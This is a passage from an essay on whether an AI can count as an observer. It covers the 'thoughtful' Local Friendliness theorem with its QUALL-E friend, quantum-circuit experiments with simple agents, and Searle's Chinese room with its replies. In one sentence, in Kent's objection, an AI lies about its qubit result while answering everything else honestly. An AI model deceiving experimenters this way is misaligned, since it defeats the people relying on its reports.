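Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, replaced the unstated condition with explicit assumptions. The friend in their thought experiment is QUALL-E, a human-level AI on a quantum computer. They proved that four metaphysical assumptions contradict two technological ones, and the version they published in 2023 has the same structure. For each assumption, they also named an approach to quantum theory that rejects it.

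| Assumption | What it means | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | Free choices are uncorrelated with relevant events outside their future light cones | De Broglie and Bohm's theory, in which distant particles influence each other |
| Physicalism | Every thought depends on a physical process in a bounded region of space and time | A version of many worlds with a single mind outside the physical world |
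| Ego Absolutism | "My communicable thoughts are absolutely real" | Everett, QBism and relational quantum mechanics |
| Friendliness | If someone shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine in open-ended conversation, they have thoughts, and those they communicate are as real as mine | Theories of random collapse, on which QUALL-E's thoughts would not be real in the way a person's are |
| Human-level AI | A digital computer can run one | The physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks human intelligence isn't computable |
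| Universal quantum computing | It is possible on a very large scale and at high speed | Chalmers and McQueen's theory that consciousness causes collapse |

"My" refers to whoever is reading the assumption. If my thoughts are absolutely real and QUALL-E's are as real as mine, then there is an absolute fact about what QUALL-E thought on seeing its qubit. Physicalism gives that thought a place and a time, so Local Agency can apply to it. The inequality then follows as before, with QUALL-E's thought in place of Charlie's result. A sceptic can still say that QUALL-E observed nothing, but would have to reject one of the four metaphysical assumptions if the experiment violated the inequality. Those assumptions don't make a detector's click absolute, so Alice and Bob must also be people, or human-level AIs, who think about their results.

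In the proposed experiment, people first talk to QUALL-E until they accept its intelligence, and the computer can work like an ordinary one while they do. QUALL-E then observes a qubit, thinks about the result and sends Alice a message. She either reads the message or returns it unread and runs the computer backwards. If QUALL-E thinks at human speed, the thought and its reversal each take about a second, so Bob has to be about a light-second away, which is most of the distance to the Moon. Wiseman and colleagues also require QUALL-E's consent, since it might object to losing a second of its life or fear that the reversal would destroy it. It might also need the right to stop Alice from reversing a particular run.

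Ideally, QUALL-E could confirm afterwards that it had seen a definite result. The physicist David Deutsch suggested in 1985 that the AI could write down that it knew the qubit's value, without writing which value, and that this note could survive the reversal. Wiseman and colleagues doubt that such a note could be genuine. If QUALL-E wrote it while thinking about one value, the thought might change some detail of the note, such as a comma, which would be enough to spoil the reversal. So QUALL-E could only produce a message it had fixed in advance, which would be no evidence of what it had thought. The experimenters would have to trust QUALL-E, as they trust human colleagues, and repeat the experiment with other AIs.

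The 2022 version of the paper estimates what the computer would need. It starts from guesses that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second and 10¹⁵ bits of memory. A reversible computer can't overwrite intermediate results, so it needs about 10¹⁹ bits. Adding some working space brings this to 3 × 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits, each made of perhaps a thousand physical ones. One second of thought would take about 10¹⁴ successive steps of 189 microseconds, or almost 600 years. With a computer that slow, Bob would have to be hundreds of light-years away.

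Wiseman and colleagues hope that faster hardware and better error correction will shorten this time by a factor of 10⁴ to 10⁶, and that exploiting the structure of the AI program will shorten it by another factor of 10³ or 10⁴. The most optimistic combination would bring QUALL-E up to human speed. They were aiming for an experiment that might be possible within decades, but *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* regards it as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

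Of the two technological assumptions, the one about quantum computing is now much the harder to meet, however people end up judging human-level ability in AI. In 2022 the paper's example of an AI that might develop into QUALL-E was GPT-3, and language models have since become far more capable.

### Two friends in the laboratory, or none that count

In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, Kent (2023) replied that the 2022 version's assumptions don't imply the inequality. Suppose that observing the qubit splits QUALL-E into two thinkers, one who sees 0 and one who sees 1. Both have absolutely real thoughts, so Ego Absolutism and Friendliness hold. But Alice's answer no longer has to match a single result. When she asks what QUALL-E saw, she reaches one of the two thinkers, and the assumptions don't require an earlier fact about which one it would be. The only remaining limit is that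 Alice and Bob can't signal to each other faster than light, which quantum theory respects.

This resembles many worlds, but in Kent's story there is only one Alice and one world, and the two thinkers become one again after she measures. Kent thinks some existing theories might allow this. If reality consists of matter spread out in space with a certain density, the laboratory could briefly contain two friends of half the normal density, and it isn't obvious that a half-density brain would fail to think.

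This gap is easy to close by assuming, as Kent suggests, that a conscious observer has at most one successor at any later time and at most one predecessor at any earlier time. But anyone who dislikes the theorem's conclusion can then reject this assumption instead of the others. The assumption may also be less attractive for an AI than for a person, since people routinely start several copies of a program from the same saved state.

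Kent's other objection is about the word "thoughts", which Wiseman and colleagues chose in order to avoid arguments about consciousness. They defended Ego Absolutism by appealing to Descartes, who was more certain of his own thinking than of anything else. Kent replies that this certainty covers only conscious thoughts. People also have unconscious thoughts, which affect their behaviour and which an observant friend may notice before they do. Descartes's argument gives no reason to be more certain that these are real than that any other brain process is. If all of QUALL-E's thoughts were unconscious, they might not be real in the sense Ego Absolutism requires, even if it could converse as well as a person.

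Kent therefore proposes restricting the assumptions to conscious thoughts. This makes Friendliness much more controversial, since it would imply that any sufficiently intelligent and honest AI is conscious. Integrated information theory, for example, implies that for any conscious network one could build an unconscious one that behaves identically. Kent concludes that the experiment can't be truly persuasive without an evidence-based theory of consciousness, but he still thinks it worth pursuing, partly because its results might help to find such a theory.

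This objection weakens the case for the assumptions but does not affect the proof, as Kent acknowledges. A functionalist can still accept Friendliness as it stands. Someone who thinks that only conscious observers count can reject it, but the theorem has then served part of its purpose, because that person has had to say which assumption is false.

Kent adds that an AI could lie about its qubit while conversing honestly about everything else. Wiseman and colleagues' answer is to repeat the experiment with several AIs. This would help if a single program were dishonest, but less if all of them shared a fault.

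### Agents that guess and bet

Laux and Cavalcanti took a small step towards QUALL-E by building friends that use what they record. On a quantum computer, Charlie's measurement can be a single operation that copies the value of his qubit into a memory qubit. This counts as getting a result for Charlie, but it is a reversible interaction for Alice, who can undo it along with everything he did afterwards.

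The reflex agent turns a switch on if it records 1 and leaves the switch off if it records 0. The guessing agent records a first result and predicts a second one. Between the two measurements, the circuit rotates the qubit by π/3, so the results agree with probability cos²(π/6) = 3/4. The agent therefore guesses that the second result will equal the first.

The betting agent plays a game that pays 1 if the second result is 1. The probability of winning is 1/4 if the first result was 0 and 3/4 if it was 1. The rules require a stake at least equal to this probability, so the best policy is to stake exactly 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first result, and break even on average. As a control, a fourth agent always stakes 3/4. It wins half the time, so it loses 1/4 per game on average. The experimenters worked out the policies beforehand and built them into the circuits, so none of the agents calculates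 probabilities during a run.

They ran each agent on an IBM processor in ten runs of 10,000 shots, where a shot is one execution of the circuit. They also simulated the circuits with and without noise. In the noiseless simulations, S was between 0.826 and 0.831 for all four agents, as theory predicts.

| Agent | Two-qubit gates when Alice asks / reverses | S in the noisy simulation | S on the processor |
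|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 3 / 5 | 0.679 | 0.465 ± 0.009 |
| Guessing | 4 / 7 | 0.666 | 0.435 ± 0.013 |
| Fixed stake | 4 / 7 | 0.676 | 0.378 ± 0.019 |
| Betting | 5 / 9 | 0.663 | 0.306 ± 0.012 |

All four agents violated the inequality by far more than three standard errors. They also mostly behaved as designed in the shots where Alice asked for the result. (When she reversed the measurement, she also erased the guess or bet.) The reflex agent's switch matched its memory 95.8% of the time, and the guessing agent was right 71.5% of the time, against an ideal of 75%. When scored by the second result in memory, the betting agent lost 0.03 per game and the fixed-stake agent lost 0.27. The wallet's record of the payout was less reliable, disagreeing with that result in about 18% of shots.

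The violation shrinks as the agents become more complicated, but more complicated agents also need more gates, and each gate adds noise. Laux and Cavalcanti say that ordinary noise can explain the decline, though their data can't exclude an additional effect, such as better observers being harder to put in a superposition. Comparing the guessing and fixed-stake agents gives a little evidence against such an effect. Both use the same number of two-qubit gates, and the guessing agent, which acts on its first result, had the larger violation.

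Alice may also misread Charlie's memory. If she does so with probability ε, Local Friendliness allows S to reach 4ε. Separate calibration circuits put ε at no more than about 2.3% for any agent. That would raise the limit to about 0.09, still well below every measured value. The calibration doesn't guarantee that the error was this small in the actual experiment.

Two larger loopholes remain. Alice, Bob and Charlie were qubits on the same chip, so an influence travelling slower than light could have linked their results. Ruling this out for the longest circuit would require a separation of about 1.8 km. Qubits on the same processor also chose the settings, so the choices and the results may have had common causes. Using separate devices and an outside source of random settings would address both loopholes, but the devices would have to share entangled qubits.

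If the betting agent observes its qubit, a violation that isn't due to the loopholes means that either observed events are not absolute or Local Agency is false. The violation doesn't show that these circuits are observers, and S can't measure how good an observer the friend is, because its ideal value is the same for a single memory qubit and for a betting agent.

### Making the friend larger

Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, scaled up the friend's record instead of its behaviour. They measured the friend by its "branch factor", which is high when its two states are easy to tell apart but hard to interfere with each other. In the simplest case, the friend consists of n qubits that all become 0 or all become 1. Telling these states apart takes an operation on one qubit, while swapping them means flipping all n. The branch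 factor is the difference between these two counts, n − 1. For a friend of one qubit, such as the photon's path, it is zero.

Zeng and colleagues found violations up to a branch factor of 4 on an IBM processor and 16 on a Quantinuum machine, where Charlie consisted of 17 qubits. They found none above a branch factor of zero on two other IBM processors. Like the agent experiment, theirs did not separate the parties in a way that would rule out ordinary signals. They estimated how often the friend was in the intended state from the machines' known error rates rather than measuring it directly.

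A high branch factor means that a record is so widespread that its two versions hardly ever interfere, which is true of records in people and detectors but not in single photons. It is a poor guide to whether the friend does anything with the record. The 17 qubits hold the same bit 17 times, and no later action depends on it. The betting agent keeps a much smaller record but acts on it, which brings it closer to Everett's machine with a memory. QUALL-E would presumably both keep a widespread record and act on it, and Zeng and colleagues guess that a computer able to run it could reach a branch factor of about 10¹⁹. Nobody has calculated the branch factor of a human brain, or even of a photon detector, so it is unclear how far 16 is from the figure for anything that people would agree is an observer.

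If violations continued up to friends like QUALL-E, it would become increasingly hard to keep Local Friendliness by denying that the friends observe anything. If the violations stopped at a certain branch factor, that threshold could be a sign of collapse and would suggest a physical definition of an observer. But noise also makes violations disappear as the friend grows, so experimenters would first need to show that the machine was still accurate enough at that size for quantum theory to predict a violation.

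## The Chinese room argument and the replies to it

The proposed experiment with QUALL-E assumes that anyone who converses as well as a person has thoughts. An argument that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980 challenges this assumption. Searle argued that a computer with the right program could answer questions perfectly without understanding anything. If he is right, a machine could discuss the temperature of a bath as well as any physicist without attaching any meaning to "100 °C".

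### The man in the room

Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could make the same inference because it contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story and explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

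In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he sends back answers, and the rules a program. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

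The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the argument against strong AI roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Before Searle, others had imagined people acting as computers. In 1948, the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that someone could follow without knowing how to play. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. In Searle's version, one person does all the work, so he can tell us whether he understands the result.

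In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. The third premise says that following the right rules neither constitutes meaning nor guarantees it. The Chinese room is meant to support this premise, because the man follows all the rules without knowing what any of the symbols mean.

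One objection is that a running computer is more than syntax. David Chalmers parodied the argument by replacing programs with recipes. In his version, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The parody exploits an ambiguity in the word "program", which can mean a printed text or the physical process of running it. Nobody thinks the text understands anything, but it takes a further argument to show that the process can't produce understanding. Searle's argument for this is that a man or a set of water pipes could run the same program without understanding Chinese. So the formal version still depends on whether examples like the room lack understanding.

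### What Searle does not claim

Searle agrees that machines can think, because brains are machines. He also thinks people could build a thinking machine if they reproduced the relevant causal powers of the brain. He even accepts that a digital computer can think, in the sense that people can think and can be described as running any number of programs. He denies only that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program.

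Some critics replied that future engineers might build devices with whatever causal powers understanding requires, and would call those devices AI. Searle's only objection to this "many mansions" reply was that it gave up the claim he was attacking, that mental processes are computations on formal symbols.

The argument also sets no limit on how intelligently machines can behave. By assumption, the room answers as well as a native speaker, so a program that passes difficult exams is not a counterexample. The argument does not show that any particular AI system lacks understanding, because the system's hardware or connection to the world might give it understanding. Searle did believe that the computers of his day understood nothing, and he contrasted this with his own partial understanding of German.

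### A clerk with a rulebook

Searle's question changes somewhat if the room produces measurements instead of answers about stories. Suppose a clerk in a windowless office receives slips of paper with two numbers on them, such as 3.100 and 25. His rulebook tells him to look up the second number in a table, add the entry beside it to the first number and find where the total falls in another column. He then writes "100.1 °C" on a new slip. The numbers came from the thermocouple in the bath and a thermometer on the wall, but the clerk knows no physics and thinks "°C" is a decoration. Such a clerk is plausible, since Turing wrote instructions during the Second World War for human "computers", who didn't need to know what their calculations were for.

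It would be odd to say that the clerk has measured the temperature of the bath. He would have done the same sums if someone had made up the numbers, and he couldn't say what the result describes. The rulebook's author understood thermocouples and chose the measurement model, but she had no information about this bath and may have died before anyone filled it.

The thermocouple, the voltmeter, the clerk and the book together have a better claim to have measured the temperature, because they respond to the water and give the same result that counted as a measurement when a technician worked it out. Someone who thinks that only people measure things could say that the manager who reads the slip has measured the temperature by using this arrangement. The philosopher Fred Dretske took this view of adding machines. He thought that people add by using the machines, which don't themselves add.

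This alternative is less attractive if nobody reads the slip. Suppose the slip goes into a machine that switches off the heater whenever the number exceeds 40. The bath then stays at a safe temperature because of what the thermocouple detected, while the manager is asleep. It seems natural to say that the arrangement measured the temperature and that nobody understood the result. If so, a system can measure something without understanding it, and Searle's argument doesn't show that an AI system can't measure.

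The clerk would write "100.1 °C" even if people were sitting comfortably in the water. A longer rulebook could tell him how to compare his result with marks from a camera, what to write if someone questions the result and when to withdraw it. With enough such rules, the book would be much like the one in the Chinese room. One could ask again whether something in the office understood temperature, even if the clerk didn't.

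### The system and the virtual mind

According to the systems reply, the man understands no Chinese, but this does not settle whether the program produces understanding. He is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, his notes and the stores of symbols. On this view, Searle's argument treats the man as the whole system, although his role is more like that of a computer's processor.

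Searle answers by having the man memorize everything, including the rules, then leave the room and do the calculations in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese, because everything in the system is also in him.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can contain something with abilities that he lacks. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the catcher may know no mathematics. Searle replies that any Chinese subsystem in the man knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this assumes what he needs to show, since the same subsystem can answer questions about who ate what. Searle accuses his critics of insisting without argument that the system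 must understand. Both complaints seem fair. The systems reply exposes a gap in the argument against strong AI, but it doesn't show that strong AI is true.

Searle also argues that the reply implies that far too many things are intelligent. One can describe a stomach as processing information, he says, so it might understand something too. This objection is weaker, because nobody knows how to read a stomach's states to get correct answers to new questions about a story, and anyone who invented a way to do so would have to work out the answers first.

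According to the virtual mind reply, which Marvin Minsky and others suggested in 1980, the one who understands need not be the man or the system. Running the program might create a new agent, much as a games console creates a character with abilities the console doesn't have. The philosopher David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, points out that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't describe Searle. The program might also answer questions in Korean, giving different memories and denying that it knows any Chinese. It would be strange to credit one man with both sets of beliefs.

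Searle's answer to the subsystems idea applies here too, because calling the symbol handling a virtual mind gives the symbols no more meaning than they had before. Roger Penrose, who largely agrees with Searle, imagines a room the size of India in which the inhabitants carry out the steps. He finds it implausible that this would create a disembodied understanding that none of them noticed. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never adequately answered the virtual mind reply.

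Cole's examples show that if the program creates understanding, that understanding needn't be Searle's, but they don't show that the program creates any. A novelist can give two characters conflicting memories without creating two minds. The reply is still useful for thinking about language models, because a single network can hold many conversations at once and play a different character in each. Someone who asks whether "the model" understands may be asking about the network, one of the characters or the whole system the company runs.

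### Sensors and simulated neurons

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a program shut in a room understands nothing, but deny that this applies to a program connected to the world. They argue that a computer in a robot with cameras and arms could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. They thus accept Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, but hold that interaction with the world can supply the missing meaning.

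Searle welcomes the concession, since strong AI was supposed to be a view about programs alone. He then puts himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from its camera, and some of those he sends out move its legs, but he doesn't know this. To him, the camera only adds more symbols to handle. The clerk with the rulebook is already in this situation, because his numbers come from a sensor in the water but he learns nothing about water from them.

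The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of causal connection between symbols and the world, so its failure wouldn't rule out other kinds. Tim Crane suggests that the man wouldn't stay ignorant for long if he acted among Chinese speakers. The clerk might also notice that a cloud of steam drifts past his door whenever he writes a number near 100. But both would be cases of ordinary human learning, and wouldn't show that the original program had understood anything.

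Whether a sensor is enough therefore depends on what makes a symbol refer to something. If the right causal link is sufficient, "100.1 °C" can be about the bath regardless of what the clerk knows. Searle ties meaning to states that are at least potentially conscious, so in his view no sensor could supply it.

The brain simulator reply is that a program need not leave out whatever makes people understand. The program could reproduce every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. If the speaker understands the story, it seems arbitrary to deny that the program does. Searle finds this reply odd coming from supporters of strong AI, because they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He also replaces the rulebook with a huge set of water pipes arranged like the neurons, and the man opens and closes the valves. Searle says that neither the man nor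 the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to produce mental states.

But Searle is now relying on the impression that plumbing can't understand, rather than on what he himself would or wouldn't understand. Neurons might make the same impression on someone who had never heard of them. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland point out that no single neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes a similar point about conscious experience, arguing that a film of a brain isn't conscious, but that this doesn't show that a machine with the brain's causal organisation can't be.

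Searle's position is harder to hold when a brain's neurons are replaced gradually. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical patient, Otto, whose surgeons replace his failing neurons one by one with artificial ones that Searle controls by radio from his room. Each replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, so Otto keeps talking as before. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested that on Searle's view such a person would keep speaking but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle can accept this, but he then has to say when the meaning stops, or how understanding could fade without the person ever mentioning it.

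Another reply combines these features in a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves exactly like a person. Searle agrees that it would be rational to credit this robot with understanding if we knew nothing about how it worked. He would change his mind if he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

### Other minds and intuitions

People judge one another's understanding by behaviour. The other minds reply is that if a computer behaves in the same way, it seems unfair to deny that it understands. On this view, Searle is wrong to set aside the behaviour once he knows that a program produces it.

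Searle answers that his question is what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Since he could produce the right answers without understanding Chinese, understanding must be more than producing them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding is just the behaviour, but it is less helpful to someone who meets an intelligent alien and has to decide whether it understands English. Searle has to say what extra thing he attributes to people, and why their behaviour is evidence of it when the alien's or the machine's is not. If no observation could reveal the difference, it is also hard to see how evolution could have favoured creatures that really understand over creatures that only seem to.

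Asking a machine whether it understands isn't much help. In 2024, ChatGPT said that it understood English words, but when someone then asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it said that the argument did apply and that it didn't truly understand meaning.

The intuition reply is that Searle's whole argument rests on an intuition that may be wrong. Searle finds it "quite obvious" that he would understand no Chinese, and most readers agree, but people can misjudge such unfamiliar situations. The Churchlands compare the room to a dark room in which someone waves a magnet. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of such waves, yet the room stays dark. This does not show that Maxwell was wrong, because the waves oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see.

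Searle's room would be slow too. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word it writes. A man who did one calculation every second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word or piece of a word. Daniel Dennett thinks speed matters because a creature that reacts too slowly to its surroundings isn't intelligent in any practical sense. Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right about understanding, since aliens who thought a thousand times faster than people would have no reason to conclude that people understand nothing. But the room would be so slow that probably nobody can imagine it well enough to be confident about whether it would contain any understanding.

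Searle defends the argument by saying that it needs only clear cases. He understands English, he doesn't understand Chinese, and borderline cases can't change either fact. This is convincing about the man, but the argument also needs the room and the water pipes to be clear cases, and his defence doesn't show that they are.

### Does a computer need an observer?

Searle later developed a second argument, which he said he should have seen ten years earlier. He presented it to the American Philosophical Association in 1990 in an address called *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* The Chinese room takes for granted that computers manipulate symbols. The second argument denies even this, unless someone interprets the computer's states as symbols:

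1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to rules.
2. Physics doesn't determine which physical states are symbols. A voltage is a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1.
3. So people assign computations to physical processes rather than discovering them there.
4. So something is a computer only relative to an observer who interprets it as one.

In a reply printed in The New York Review of Books, Searle says the Chinese room argument showed that semantics isn't intrinsic to syntax, and his second argument adds that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics. He claimed that one could even interpret the molecules in a wall as running WordStar, an early word processor. If he is right, computing can't turn a machine into an observer, because there must already be an observer before the machine computes anything.

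*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends this view with a more modest example, an electronic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes either of two functions, depending on how one labels its voltages.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
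| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The same gate computes AND with the first labelling and OR with the second. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, while OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind uses a similar argument against conscious AI in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He holds that only an agent with experiences can divide continuous physical quantities into a finite set of meaningful symbols. Computation would then depend on experience and couldn't produce it. Lerchner doesn't restrict consciousness to living things, but he thinks a conscious machine would be conscious because of its physical make-up, not its program.

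*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) gives the best-known answer. It responds to a more detailed argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so one can label all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and all the others "B". Under this labelling, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, and a similar labelling would match it to any other automaton of this kind.

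Chalmers objects that the labels describe only what happened to the rock on one occasion. To carry out a computation, a system must move to a state labelled B *whenever* it is in one labelled A. If a gust of wind had cooled the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state with no label. The system must also have the right transitions for states it never enters. If the automaton's rules include a move from C to D, the system must have physical states that correspond to C and D, and the first must lead to the second.

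Chalmers then shows that even these conditions are easy to meet for automata without inputs. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, one can match the clock's successive states to one run of the automaton. With the dial at 2, one can match them to a run that starts from a state the first run left out, and so on until every state of the automaton has a match. All the transitions are reliable, so anything with a clock and a dial carries out every automaton without inputs. Chalmers therefore bases his account on automata that take inputs and whose states consist of many parts that affect one another. A physical system needs a very specific causal structure to carry out one of these.

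After the clerk has processed one slip, someone could find a labelling under which the molecules in his office wall went through matching steps. But if the slip had said 2.484 instead of 3.100, the clerk would have written a temperature of about 85 °C, while the molecules would have moved just as they did before.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that over a limited time any open physical system still goes through a sequence of states that matches a given run of a program. If running a program is meant to produce experience, it is puzzling that transitions that never took place should make a difference. This is a serious difficulty for computational theories of consciousness, but much less of one for measurement, which depends heavily on what the instrument would have shown under other conditions. A thermometer stuck at 100 °C isn't measuring the temperature of boiling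 water, even though its reading is correct.

Chalmers's conditions don't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, because its output is correct for every input under either labelling. But this leaves a choice between two closely related functions, so it doesn't show that the gate computes whatever anyone likes. And if the gate's output controls a heater, the heater comes on only when both inputs are high, whatever people call the voltages. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) draws a similar distinction. The argument from labels defeats the view that a computation under any freely chosen interpretation is enough for consciousness, but not the view that consciousness depends on the organisation a system physically has.

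So a computer doesn't need an observer to have its causal structure. This answers Searle's second argument better than his first, because even if a network's structure is a physical fact, one can still ask what makes one of its states mean 100 °C.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank's team wrote the program's knowledge of restaurants by hand, whereas a language model gets its knowledge from training. Several recent writers think this difference weakens Searle's argument.

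Chang-Eop Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese room is persuasive largely because people picture a man turning the pages of a fixed book. Only the written rules relate the book's symbols to one another, and the man can't tell whether a question is about emotions or geography. In a trained network, related words have related internal representations, and some models can occasionally report on their own internal states, though Kim doesn't conclude that these models understand. He divides understanding into three parts: internal states that reflect the structure of the world, access to those states, and conscious experience. The Chinese room scores near zero on structure and access but high on experience, because the man is conscious. Language models have some structure and limited access, and nobody knows whether they have experience.

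Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and declares the Chinese room argument dead. It illustrates a model's learned representations with a small map of animals whose coordinates are deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), so the rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A language model's map has thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to be close together on it. Nonzero counts this as semantics, and adds that models with cameras also connect the word "apple" to actual apples.

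A defender of Searle can reply that learned rules are still syntactic. Searle allowed the man "any formal program you like", and a trained network can be written out as one. The man could do its multiplications, but he would find (8, 3) no more informative than a squiggle, since he could not learn from the page that 8 has to do with danger. He could even carry out the training by guessing the next symbol in a Chinese text, comparing his guess with the real one and following a rule for adjusting the numbers in his book. In the end he would have produced the whole rulebook without learning what a hamburger is. A model's numbers also usually stay fixed while people use it, so in that respect the book is as static as Searle's.

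This rejoinder shows that learning alone does not refute the argument, and Kim accepts that the argument's formal structure may survive. But the rejoinder still relies on inferring what the system lacks from what the man lacks, so the systems reply applies to it just as it did to the original room.

Kim also underrates Searle's rulebook. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that people outside the room could ask infinitely many arithmetic problems in Chinese. Even a list of the sums of all pairs of four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries, whereas the method children learn needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. A book that could pass the test would have to contain methods like this, which reflect how numbers work, and presumably something similar for restaurants. Searle's room must therefore already contain much of the structure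 that Kim finds in trained networks, although the picture of a man turning pages makes that structure easy to overlook.

Learning does change where the understanding behind the answers could have come from. Searle held that whatever meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is only in the minds of its programmers and users. This was plausible for Schank's program, whose programmers wrote down what they knew about restaurants. Nobody wrote down a language model's rules for talking about hamburgers. One can trace its knowledge to the millions of people who wrote its training text, but none of them worked out how to combine it all. Likewise, if the clerk's book held a learned instrument's fitted numbers, it would have no author who had understood the correction for the room.

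Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against what they call the redescription fallacy. Because developers first train a model to predict text, some people infer that predicting text is all it does and that it therefore can't reason. Saying that a system only manipulates symbols can mislead in the same way. The description may be true, just as it is true that neurons only exchange chemical and electrical signals, but it doesn't show whether the whole system also does something else. Millière and Buckner also report the opposing view that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because its training never connects them to the world.

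The disagreement has also shifted because Searle's conclusion changed. In 1980 he wrote about understanding and intentionality, the property of being about something. By 2010 he said the argument showed that a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". If understanding requires consciousness, a model's map of word meanings, however detailed, can't show that the model understands. If understanding doesn't require consciousness, Searle's defenders need to say what else a system lacks if it has the right abilities, organisation and connections to the world.

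The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt accepted that Searle had refuted the claim that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. But they thought it was a separate, empirical question whether some programmed computers do understand by ordinary standards, and that answering it requires a testable definition of understanding.

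## Functional criteria: judging by what a system does

One way to make understanding testable is to define it by what a system can do. Chen and colleagues call such definitions ability-based accounts, as opposed to model-based accounts, which define understanding by what is inside the system. Either kind of account can also require the system to have the right history or conscious experience.

To show how these views differ, Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found features of anxiety represented inside the system, one cites its excellent test results, one looks at what it learned from, and one asks whether it can feel anxious. They could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it understands anxiety, because each means something different by "understanding".

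### Scores and abilities

A scientist who cites test results might think that understanding consists in performing well, or only that good performance is evidence of understanding. Fever illustrates the difference, since a high body temperature is part of what a fever is, while a flushed face is only evidence of one.

This distinction matters for LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores observed distances and got 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt² and got 76%. Suppose LOOK-UP's table and the test covered only whole numbers of seconds, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives ½ × 9.81 × 2.5² ≈ 30.7 metres, while LOOK-UP can't answer because it has no entry for that time.

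A sensible ability-based account equates understanding with the ability to predict falls across a range of cases, most of which nobody will ever test, rather than with the test score. On this account, EQUATION had the wider ability all along, and the first test was poor evidence of it. If understanding were the test score, LOOK-UP would have understood falling objects better until the new question came up, and EQUATION would come out ahead once the testers added enough questions like it. It would be strange for LOOK-UP to lose its understanding this way, since neither program would have changed. Chen and colleagues point out that AI researchers usually treat benchmarks, their standard sets of test questions, as evidence of some more general ability.

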